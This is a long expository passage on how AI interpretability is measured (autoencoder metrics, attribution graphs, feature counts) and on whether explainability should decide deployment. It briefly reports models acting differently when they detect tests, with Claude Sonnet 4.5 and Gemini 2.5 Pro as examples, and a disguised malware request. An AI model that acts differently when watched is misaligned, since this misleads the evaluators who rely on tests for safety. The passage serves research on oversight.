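Completeness is one of the five dimensions on which Barez and colleagues want researchers to judge explanations, and they give three formulas for it. Loss recovery uses a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

loss recovery = (reconstructed loss − ablated loss) ÷ (original loss − ablated loss)

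Researchers measure the original loss on the unchanged model. They measure the reconstructed loss by replacing the real activity with the autoencoder's copy and letting the rest of the model run as usual. They measure the ablated loss by removing the activity, for example by setting it to zero or to its average.

Suppose the original loss is 2.0 and the reconstructed loss is 2.4. If the ablated loss is 10, loss recovery is

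(2.4 − 10) ÷ (2.0 − 10) = 95%

If the ablated loss is 4, it is

(2.4 − 4) ÷ (2.0 − 4) = 80%

The autoencoder and the damage it does to the model's predictions are the same in both cases. A researcher can therefore get a better score by choosing a more destructive kind of ablation, so a loss recovery figure means little without the ablated loss.

Even at 95%, the model's ability can be seriously reduced. If the loss rises from 2.0 to 2.4 nats, the probability the model gives the correct token (as a geometric average) falls by about a third, from about 14% to about 9%.

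In 2024, OpenAI expressed the damage in a more revealing way, as lost training compute. When it replaced some of GPT-4's internal activity with an autoencoder's copy, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the compute. GPT-4 is now old and autoencoders have improved, but the comparison is still good because it doesn't depend on how researchers ablate the activity.

Unexplained variance compares the copy with the activity directly:

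unexplained variance = average of (real activity − copy)² ÷ average of (real activity − mean activity)²

Suppose a neuron's activity on four prompts is 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a copy gives 3, 4, 5 and 8. The squared errors add up to 2, and the squared distances from the mean of 5 add up to 20, so 10% of the variance is unexplained. The later layers may not use that 10%, or it may determine whether our applicant gets her loan. The formula gives 10% in both cases, whereas loss recovery at least reflects whether the missing activity affects predictions.

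For behavioural coverage, researchers pick a behaviour, ablate the parts they think are responsible, and measure the effect on each prompt:

behavioural coverage = (prompts on which the effect is at least the threshold) ÷ (all prompts)

The formula ignores whether the effect is positive or negative. Suppose the effects on five loan prompts are 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.1, four prompts qualify and coverage is 80%. With a threshold of 0.5, only one qualifies and coverage is 20%.

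Even with a sensible threshold, behavioural coverage is better described as the share of prompts on which the parts matter than as a measure of how much of the behaviour they explain. If the model's score for "refuse" is 6 on every prompt, the largest effect, 0.9, is only 15% of the score, yet coverage at the lower threshold is still 80%. Parts that push the model towards approving the loan would count too, because the formula ignores the sign of the effect.

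### Good scores on random networks

The earlier advice to compare explanations with those for a random network also applies to autoencoders. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoders trained on normal Pythia models with autoencoders trained on versions whose weights were replaced with random numbers. Pythia is a family of open language models built for research.

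A language model wrote an explanation of each sampled feature, then used it to judge whether the right tokens were highlighted in a set of texts. In many settings, the scores were about as good for the random networks as for the trained ones, and the autoencoders' reconstructions were about as accurate. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every token new random numbers each time it appeared.

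Heap and colleagues suggest that much of the structure comes from the text. Most words are rare, and a random network preserves some of that pattern. Features from the random networks tended to respond to one token or a few. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. A feature for the word "mortgage" is easy to explain in either kind of network, so finding one isn't evidence of a computation the model learned.

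This is a problem for unexplained variance and for the readability of labels. It is much less of a problem for loss recovery, because a random network predicts so badly, with or without the copy, that the score is meaningless for it. The experiment shows that a high average score can't establish that the trained models' features are real, but it doesn't show that they are spurious.

Another check is to train the autoencoder twice. Barez and colleagues report that two runs on the same data, with different random seeds, often share fewer than half of their features. Common and clear-cut features tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot. If each run finds 10 million features and 4.5 million of them match, it is unclear whether researchers have found 10 million features or 15.5 million. Both autoencoders could have a loss recovery of 95%, just as many different circuits could compute XOR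 perfectly. This is worrying for a person with an unusual application, because the features relevant to her case are probably among the less stable.

### From features to circuits

Like a dictionary of neurons, a list of active features leaves out how they combine to produce an answer. A circuit is a small set of parts together with the connections through which they produce a particular behaviour. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how Anthropic looks for circuits with attribution graphs:

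1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder. An autoencoder copies activity at one place, whereas a transcoder imitates what a layer's neurons do to their input. Each of its features can also contribute to all the later layers.
2. Run the model on one prompt and substitute the transcoder's features for the neurons. Keep the attention patterns from the original run, and add an "error node" wherever the features fall short, so that the output matches exactly.
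3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one. A feature with a strength of 4 and a connection of 0.5 adds 2.
4. Delete the features and connections that have little influence on the output.
5. Group features with similar meanings, then change them in the real model to see whether the graph's predictions hold.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. A more direct route from Dallas to Austin operated at the same time. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence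 that Texas was an intermediate step, because the experiment could easily have failed.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They say that this is hard to quantify. They also chose the prompts and judged the insight themselves, so the estimate isn't a share of ordinary use. Even their successful cases, they say, capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so the share of prompts explained would be close to zero if an explanation had to cover the full mechanism.

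### Other scores for the same method

Anthropic's papers also contain several less subjective scores for this method, which differ widely:

| What the researchers measured | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely next token stays the same when features replace the neurons, without error nodes | 18-layer research model | 50% of selected prompts |
| Error in reconstructing the neurons' output | 18-layer research model | 11.5% |
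| Error in reconstructing the neurons' output | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Completeness score | 18-layer research model, one example graph | 0.80 |
| Replacement score | 18-layer research model, the same graph | 0.61 |
| Satisfying insight | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 25% of prompts tried |

The 50% figure comes from deliberately hard prompts. Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is presumably higher on ordinary text. Still, small errors add up, and a reconstruction error of 11.5% was enough to change the most likely token half the time.

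The completeness and replacement scores both measure how much of the influence in a graph comes from features rather than error nodes. The completeness score counts partial explanations at each step, while the replacement score counts influence that runs through features all the way from the prompt to the output. If features supply 80% of the input at each of two steps, 64% of the influence comes through features from start to finish, and the share would be lower for longer chains of reasoning.

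Making a graph readable lowers its completeness further. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues show what happens as they delete more of the graph:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The 27-node graph is small enough for a patient person to study node by node, but its completeness score is 0.58. Quoting the 0.87 beside a picture of this graph would be misleading, even though both come from the same prompt.

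These scores also leave out attention, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but it didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, which was the step that most needed explaining. If a bank asked a model to choose between "(A) approve" and "(B) refuse", the graph might similarly show that a feature had marked B as the correct option without showing why. Such a graph could still have a high completeness score, because nothing in it has to come from an error node.

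Error nodes can also keep researchers from tracing a behavior. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capitalization, the model refused. Almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder is likely to be least accurate on strange prompts like this one, which are of particular interest to safety researchers.

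A replacement that gives the right outputs may still work differently from the original. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a transcoder trained on GPT-2 Small, a much smaller version of GPT-2 XL, that reached 59% token accuracy. Goodfire tested it on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible completion must be later than 11. Earlier research had found neurons in GPT-2 Small that boost years after the starting year and suppress years before it.

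The transcoder also had features for large numbers, but several of them responded surprisingly little to the starting year. One of the most influential could boost 62 even when the war began in 1790. Goodfire notes that a feature that looks odd alone may make sense alongside others. Still, the graph didn't just show the known mechanism more clearly.

Ameisen and colleagues found a similar gap when they changed features in the replacement model and made the same change in the original model. The two models' responses were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The Sacramento experiment is therefore stronger evidence than a high score on the graph, because Lindsey and colleagues ran it on the original model.

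Barez and colleagues still used the 50% figure in November 2026, but warned that researchers had mostly tested cross-layer transcoders on small models and short texts. The method may do better or worse on today's largest models.

### Two hundred neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of autoencoder features. This challenges the assumption behind work on autoencoders and transcoders that individual neurons mix too many concepts to be useful parts.

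Their test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has", and the strength of that preference is its score. To test a circuit, the researchers set everything outside it to its average activity:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) ÷ (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

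Faithfulness is calculated in the same way as loss recovery. If the full model scores 4.0, the circuit alone scores 3.8, and the fully ablated model scores 0, faithfulness is 95%.

Arora and colleagues also ran the opposite test, ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. If the score falls to 0.2, only 5% of the preference survives without the circuit. They call this measure completeness, and lower is better, unlike the completeness score for an attribution graph. Both tests are necessary because the rest of the model may be able to do the same job without the circuit.

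About 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect results on both, so about 0.04% of the neurons account for almost all of this behaviour. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons because researchers measured a layer's output after it had mixed its neurons together, which made the circuits about 100 times larger, and because they used a less accurate method to estimate which parts mattered.

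This result is useful because neurons are the model's actual parts, so there is no copy to introduce reconstruction error or error nodes. Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on a version of Llama and found small groups of neurons that handle steps such as getting from a city to its state.

But subject-verb agreement is among the simplest language tasks, and the sentences followed four templates. Deciding a loan application with several pages of bank statements would probably take more than 200 neurons. A circuit can also be faithful without anybody understanding it. Keeping all 459,000 neurons, for example, would give a faithfulness of 100% and explain nothing. The score is informative only for a small circuit, and people still have to work out what its neurons do. The labels from the audits of neurons would help with that.

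There is also no obvious way to add up such results. Even if researchers found faithful circuits for 1,000 behaviours, they couldn't say what percentage of a language model's behaviours that was, because nobody has a list of them all.

### How many features are there?

Some people try to avoid this problem by counting features instead:

share of features found = features found ÷ features that exist

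Even the top of this fraction is uncertain. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and the share of dead features rose steeply with the size of the autoencoder:

| Features in the autoencoder | Dead | Alive (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

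About 12 million of the 34 million features were active in the sample. A few of the dead features may be very rare, since a feature for something that occurs once in a billion tokens would probably not appear in the sample.

More features don't always mean more concepts. The smallest autoencoder had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. Whether that counts as one discovery or eleven depends on how finely one divides the model's concepts, and so does the number of features that exist.

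Templeton and colleagues tested coverage more concretely. They gave the model the name of something, took the five most active features, had Claude explain each one, and asked a person whether any explanation specifically picked out that thing. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name many of their streets, but only about 60% of the boroughs (roughly 19 of the 32) had a feature in the largest autoencoder.

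The 60% is the share of boroughs that have a feature of their own. This is a much better kind of figure than a share of all features, because everyone agrees on how many boroughs there are. The autoencoder may still have information about the other 13, because features can work in combination. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in text. Often-mentioned chemical elements nearly always had one, while obscure elements didn't. Templeton and colleagues estimate that finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take about a billion living features. An autoencoder with more features, trained on more text, would presumably fill in the missing boroughs, but there would always be rarer concepts to find, such as individual streets.

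The total number of features in the model, which is the bottom of the fraction, is a guess. Templeton and colleagues say that they have no estimate of how many features exist, and aren't sure that this is the right way to think about it. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains a guess of 67 million for Claude 3 Sonnet. This assumes that the model's activity list has about 8,200 numbers and squares that length, because theoretical work suggests that the number of things a model can represent grows with the square of the length. But Anthropic hasn't published the length, and the theory doesn't say that the number of features equals the square, so the true number could be ten times higher or lower and still fit the theory.

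A wiki on AI risk gives an explained share of 8–12% for frontier models, the most advanced ones. It doesn't derive this figure, although it supplies two numbers that somebody might use, the 34 million features found and an assumed total of 100 million to 1 billion. Dividing one by the other gives anything from 3.4% to 34%. Leaving out the dead features lowers the results again:

| Assumed total | Share with all 34 million | Share with the 12 million alive |
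|---|---|---|
| 67 million | About 50% | 18% |
| 100 million | 34% | 12% |
| 1 billion | 3.4% | 1.2% |

For 34 million features to be 8–12% of the total, the model would need to have between about 280 million and 425 million features. For 12 million to be the same share, it would need to have between 100 million and 150 million. The wiki gives no reason for either range. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding every feature, which would mean they had found about 1% or less.

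The 34 million features also come from a single layer of a medium-sized model released in March 2024. They are a poor basis for claims about the frontier models of late 2026, which have different features and probably more of them.

Even if the total number of features were known exactly, the share found would be a poor measure of how much researchers understand, because it doesn't account for how much each feature does. The autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet may have found only 1% of the middle layer's features while explaining at least 65% of the variance in its activity, because they found the common features first. The share would also count a feature for a little-known London borough as much as one that makes a model refuse loans.

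## Should the explained share decide whether a system is used?

The explained share is a poor test of whether to use a system, because a fully understood model can still be bad, and a company can safely rely on an opaque one if its answers are easy to check. But there are serious arguments for demanding some understanding, and they are strongest for models used to judge people from a table of facts and for AI systems capable enough to hide what they are doing.

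### When a readable model is just as accurate

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She points out that even if a post hoc explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the reader can't tell which.

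Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It requires more than 130 pieces of information. A model with three rules about age, sex and past offences, which a defendant could check herself, was about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks get 1% of answers wrong, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers contain at least one error.

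Rudin argues that, contrary to common belief, readable models don't have to be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful facts such as income or past convictions. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more.

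COMPAS is a weak baseline, though, so matching it doesn't show that a scorecard can match a good boosted-tree model. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Konrad and colleagues cite a study in which it did no better than a two-input model or the pooled guesses of lay people. But Rudin reports that readable models predict re-arrest about as well as standard machine learning, so her claim holds up for that task and is plausible for lending.

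Her claim has much weaker support for language. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave 400 medical cases to two language models of similar size. Steerling-8B, which passes information through 33,732 named medical concepts that people can read and change, detected 35% of the hazardous cases and raised a false alarm on 30% of the harmless ones. Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model, detected 45% and raised a false alarm on 16%. The models come from different developers, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of readability on performance.

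It is also doubtful that Steerling was readable in a useful sense. Changing the concepts related to a hazard worked no better than changing random ones, apparently because most of the model's computation happened outside its concepts. Nobody has a readable replacement for general-purpose language models yet. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, suggests in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that better measures of progress could lead to an interpretable GPT-1, a model from 2018.

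Rudin's proposed rule allows for this. It would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions only if a readable model performs equally well. The invented company could keep its chatbot but might have to replace its three tree models. The rule would still need a definition of "equally well". The tree models make 150,000 decisions a month, so an advantage of half a percentage point in accuracy means 750 more correct decisions a month. Rudin also suggests a weaker rule, under which a company that introduces an opaque model must report how accurate readable ones are. That rule would be easier to adopt, and it would show how much accuracy, if any, a readable model would sacrifice.

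### Amodei's goal for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that people can't reliably detect a deceptive model from its behaviour, because deception produces misleading behaviour. He compares relying on behaviour to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. Amodei thought extremely capable systems could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and wrote that he was "very concerned about deploying such systems without a better handle on interpretability".

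He wanted companies to disclose how they use interpretability in testing, but he did not propose a ban. He thought it was too early to make companies inspect their models' internals, because it wasn't clear what a law should require.

Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The company has between a few weeks and about thirteen months left, depending on whether that means the start or the end of the year. There is little sign that researchers have reached the goal. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues were still unsure whether current methods were suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss. Amodei allowed more time for a mature method, betting that one would exist within five to ten years.

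"Most model problems" is also a share with an unknown denominator, since nobody can count undiscovered problems. A company could instead measure its success at finding problems it has planted. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams searched for it. Several found it, some using interpretability tools. If a company planted 40 different flaws and its investigators found 30, it could report 75%. That figure would be useful, though flaws that arise on their own may be harder to find.

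Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher who criticised the audit of neurons, doubts that interpretability can provide highly reliable safeguards, though he says in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that he used to believe it could. He also acknowledges that Amodei never explicitly claimed interpretability was the only reliable way to detect deception.

### A complete account or help with particular tasks

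Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has largely stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives two main reasons: progress had been disappointing, and most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. The team prefers tasks where it can test success today, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. It tries the simplest methods first, including reading the chain of thought.

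This approach helped with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it detected signs of a test, making its safety results hard to interpret. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that they could use to suppress its awareness of being tested, and then tested it again. Nanda (2025) emphasises in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple intervention worked better than more complex methods. The intervention left the mechanism behind the awareness largely unexplained, so the explained share of the model hardly changed, but it made the safety test more informative.

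Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda recommends using a variety of checks. One is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to detect some property from a model's internal activity.

Gao thinks giving up on a complete account would be a mistake. He compares current work to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, when a proper debugger would reveal many wrong assumptions at once. People who understand why a safety method works are also more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a very different future model.

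He points to real progress. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain one simple behaviour of a language model. Attention heads are the parts of the model that move information between words, and each has 64 channels. Gao's team can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, but it had to train special models to do so.

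Gao also says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of. A regulator who required a complete explanation would therefore have to ban every language model in use. One commenter on his essay argues that this won't change, because answering even one question about a model with certainty requires showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network affects the answer, and that requires knowing about the whole network. This is a strong objection to making complete understanding a condition of use, but a much weaker one to the research, which the commenter also wants to continue.

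### Authorising a use

Konrad and colleagues call the idea that explaining a model's internals should decide whether anyone may use it the "open-box fallacy". They prefer to approve particular uses, partly because a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In a field experiment they cite, AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex management problem correctly.

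They propose a measure called Verification Coverage, which has six components. Each scores 1 if it is present and well documented, and 0 otherwise. Here is how two invented lenders might score:

| Component | Question for a lender | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Does real use stay within the approved use? | 1 | 1 |
| Verifier strength | Can somebody check the outputs? | 1 | 1 |
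| Monitoring maturity | Would the lender notice if the model got worse? | 1 | 0 |
| Accountability clarity | Is a named party responsible? | 1 | 1 |
| Contestability | Can applicants get reasons and appeal? | 0 | 1 |
| Revocation readiness | Is there a plan for withdrawing the model, with set triggers? | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | 83% | 83% |
| **Lowest component** | | 0 | 0 |

The lowest component decides the result, so neither lender may use its model yet. The average of 83% would be misleading because it sounds nearly good enough and is the same for two lenders with very different problems. At Lender A, an applicant whose file contains somebody else's debts cannot get her refusal corrected, however well the lender monitors the model's overall accuracy. At Lender B, the model could get steadily worse during a recession without anyone noticing.

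A lender that lacked all six components would also get 0, which is why Konrad and colleagues want the full list of scores published. A pass allows the responsible authority to consider the system but doesn't require it to approve the system.

The scheme still needs a pass mark, because domain coverage depends on the fraction of real use that falls within the approved use, and somebody has to decide whether 95% earns a 1. The rule is also very strict. Konrad and colleagues grade existing American and European safeguards in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice, and each area gets a low grade on at least one component, such as monitoring for credit. If a low grade counted as 0, a company that did only what current rules and practice ensure would fail in all five areas.

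Konrad and colleagues accept that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, and that evidence from inspection is necessary where nothing else is reliable. This is an important concession to Amodei, but none of the six components explicitly requires an inspection. For highly capable models, the verifier strength component would have to include inspecting the internals.

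### Two figures behind the argument

Konrad and colleagues support their case with a 53-point gap from a study by Basu and colleagues, who trained a probe on Qwen's internal activity to distinguish 144 hazardous medical cases from 256 harmless ones. The probe would rank a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time. Qwen's written answers identified only 45.1% of the hazards. Konrad and colleagues describe the difference as a gap between internal representations and "output correction", but the 45.1% was measured before anyone tried to correct the output.

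The 53-point difference is also a poor measure of the gap because the two percentages measure different things. In addition, the software checked Qwen's answers for keywords and missed some warnings. A better version raised the 45.1% to 72.9%.

The cases are also a problem, because a doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous ones, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that could only tell the doctor's writing from real messages would score about 83%, so some of the probe's success may have nothing to do with medicine.

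The attempts at correction are more relevant to Konrad and colleagues' argument. The most successful one pushed Qwen's internal activity strongly in a direction associated with correct detections. It fixed 19 of the 79 missed hazards but turned 4 of the 65 correct detections into misses, which would raise the number of hazards detected from 65 to 80 out of 144. Basu and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder and found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but changing the top 20 had no effect on any answer.

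That autoencoder learned from only 62,662 tokens and had an average of 1,455 features active at a time, compared with fewer than 300 in the much larger autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet. Better autoencoders might give better results. Still, the study shows that people can find relevant information inside a model without being able to fix its answers. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate alarm that refers cases to a person, which could be valuable even if nobody corrects the model itself.

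The other figure comes from a review of the public documents for 692 AI medical devices that the FDA authorised up to 2023. Of these documents, 62 (9.0%) contained a prospective study of the device's performance after it went on sale. Manufacturers may monitor devices without mentioning it in these documents, so the share of monitored devices could be higher, but a hospital that relies on the documents would usually have no evidence of monitoring. Only 31.6% of the documents gave information about the machine-learning technique, so Rudin's rule would be hard to apply to these devices as well.

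*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* finds that 5.2% of the devices cleared by July 2023 had reports of harm or malfunction after going on sale, and that manufacturers recalled 5.8%. Both rates are lower than for devices without AI that went through the same procedure. The AI devices may be safer, or people may be less likely to notice their failures.

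Konrad and colleagues rightly use the 9.0% to show that monitoring deserves more attention, but the figure also weakens the case for relying on verification now. A regulator who stops asking for explanations because they expect monitoring to catch errors needs to make sure the monitoring is being done.

### Surgeons and loan officers

Hospitals let surgeons operate without knowing how a surgeon's brain works. They rely on exams, supervised practice, records of outcomes, legal liability and the power to withdraw a licence. According to a summary by Konrad and colleagues, Zerilli and three co-authors argued in 2019 that people can demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. If so, someone who rejects an opaque loan model but accepts a loan officer's intuition is applying a double standard.

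A good reply is that people and models fail differently. A surgeon who passes her exams almost certainly has many simpler abilities that nobody tested. This inference is much less safe for models. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models could recognise letters but couldn't reliably count them. A model's good record on salaried applicants may be weak evidence of how it treats the self-employed.

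Models also repeat their mistakes on a much larger scale than people do. Suppose 100 loan officers each misjudge a different 1% of applicants. An applicant whom one officer misjudges can go to another bank and will probably get a fair decision. If all the banks use the same model and it misjudges 1% of applicants, those people get the same wrong answer at every bank.

In some ways, a model is easier to test than a person. Researchers can give it the same application thousands of times and change only the applicant's religion, as in the experiment described earlier, whereas a loan officer would soon notice the repetition. But some models can also detect tests. In another study that Konrad and colleagues cite, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at distinguishing records of tests from records of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

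The comparison with surgeons therefore supports using opaque models under supervision, but the kind of supervision that works for people isn't enough. Supervising a model also requires tests on similar tasks and some limit on how many decisions depend on that one model.

### Does the explanation help anyone?

If explanations are going to count towards a decision about a system, it makes sense to measure what they achieve. Barez and colleagues define explanation utility as

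explanation utility = (accuracy in predicting the model with the explanation) − (accuracy without it)

Suppose the bank's validators predict the model's decisions on 100 new applications. They get 68 right without explanations and 83 right with them, so the explanations have a utility of 15 percentage points. Unlike the score that Mayne and colleagues use, this measure doesn't adjust for how much room there was to improve. Going from 50% to 60% counts as much as going from 90% to 100%, although the second change eliminates every error.

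A related measure, debugging utility, is the share of errors that people fix with the explanation minus the share they fix without it. Debugging utility may matter more to a bank that wants to repair its model. Both measures require expensive studies with real people.

An explanation can have high utility without being faithful. Rudin describes models that predict re-arrest from age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in her data. An explanation that cites race could help people predict such a model's outputs fairly well, even though the model never uses race. A judge who believed this explanation would be wrong about why the model gave a defendant a high score. Explanation utility should therefore supplement a test of faithfulness.

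### How to reach a target without explaining anything

Imagine that a regulator requires companies to explain 90% of their AI systems. Under the faithfulness standard, the invented company with ten systems starts at 70%. It has several ways to raise the figure without improving any explanation:

| What the company does | Share of systems | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 19% |
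| Accepts any explanation, faithful or not | 100% | 100% |
| Stops counting the chatbot | 78% | 95% |
| Stops counting the chatbot and the image classifiers | 100% | 100% |
| Counts each scorecard once for each of ten branches | 93% | 19% |

The company might have a respectable reason for each of these. For example, it could describe the chatbot as office software or point out that each branch is responsible for its own lending.

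A target could also change which systems the company uses. If the company replaced its three tree models with scorecards, the readable share would rise from 40% to 70%. Rudin would approve if the scorecards were equally accurate. If they were less accurate, the company would meet its target but make more wrong loan decisions.

Researchers face similar temptations even without a legal target. Barez and colleagues complain that papers often present carefully selected examples and omit failures and coverage figures. Gao points out that nobody wants to publish a result that passes a stricter test but looks no more impressive than earlier ones. A company under regulatory pressure would presumably have at least as much reason to choose an easy test.

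A regulator could make the score harder to manipulate by fixing the standard, the unit and the weights before anybody calculates it. It could also require companies to list the systems they left out, and have outsiders choose the cases to test. Verification Coverage needs similar safeguards, because a company could try to earn a 1 for contestability by providing an appeals address where nobody replies. Konrad and colleagues suggest looking at how long appeals take and how they end, which is harder to fake.

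A regulator could check a random sample of a lender's refusal letters and count how often changing the stated reason changes the decision as the letter implied. The lender could still try to protect its score by writing vaguer letters, so the regulator would have to fail any letter that is too vague to test.
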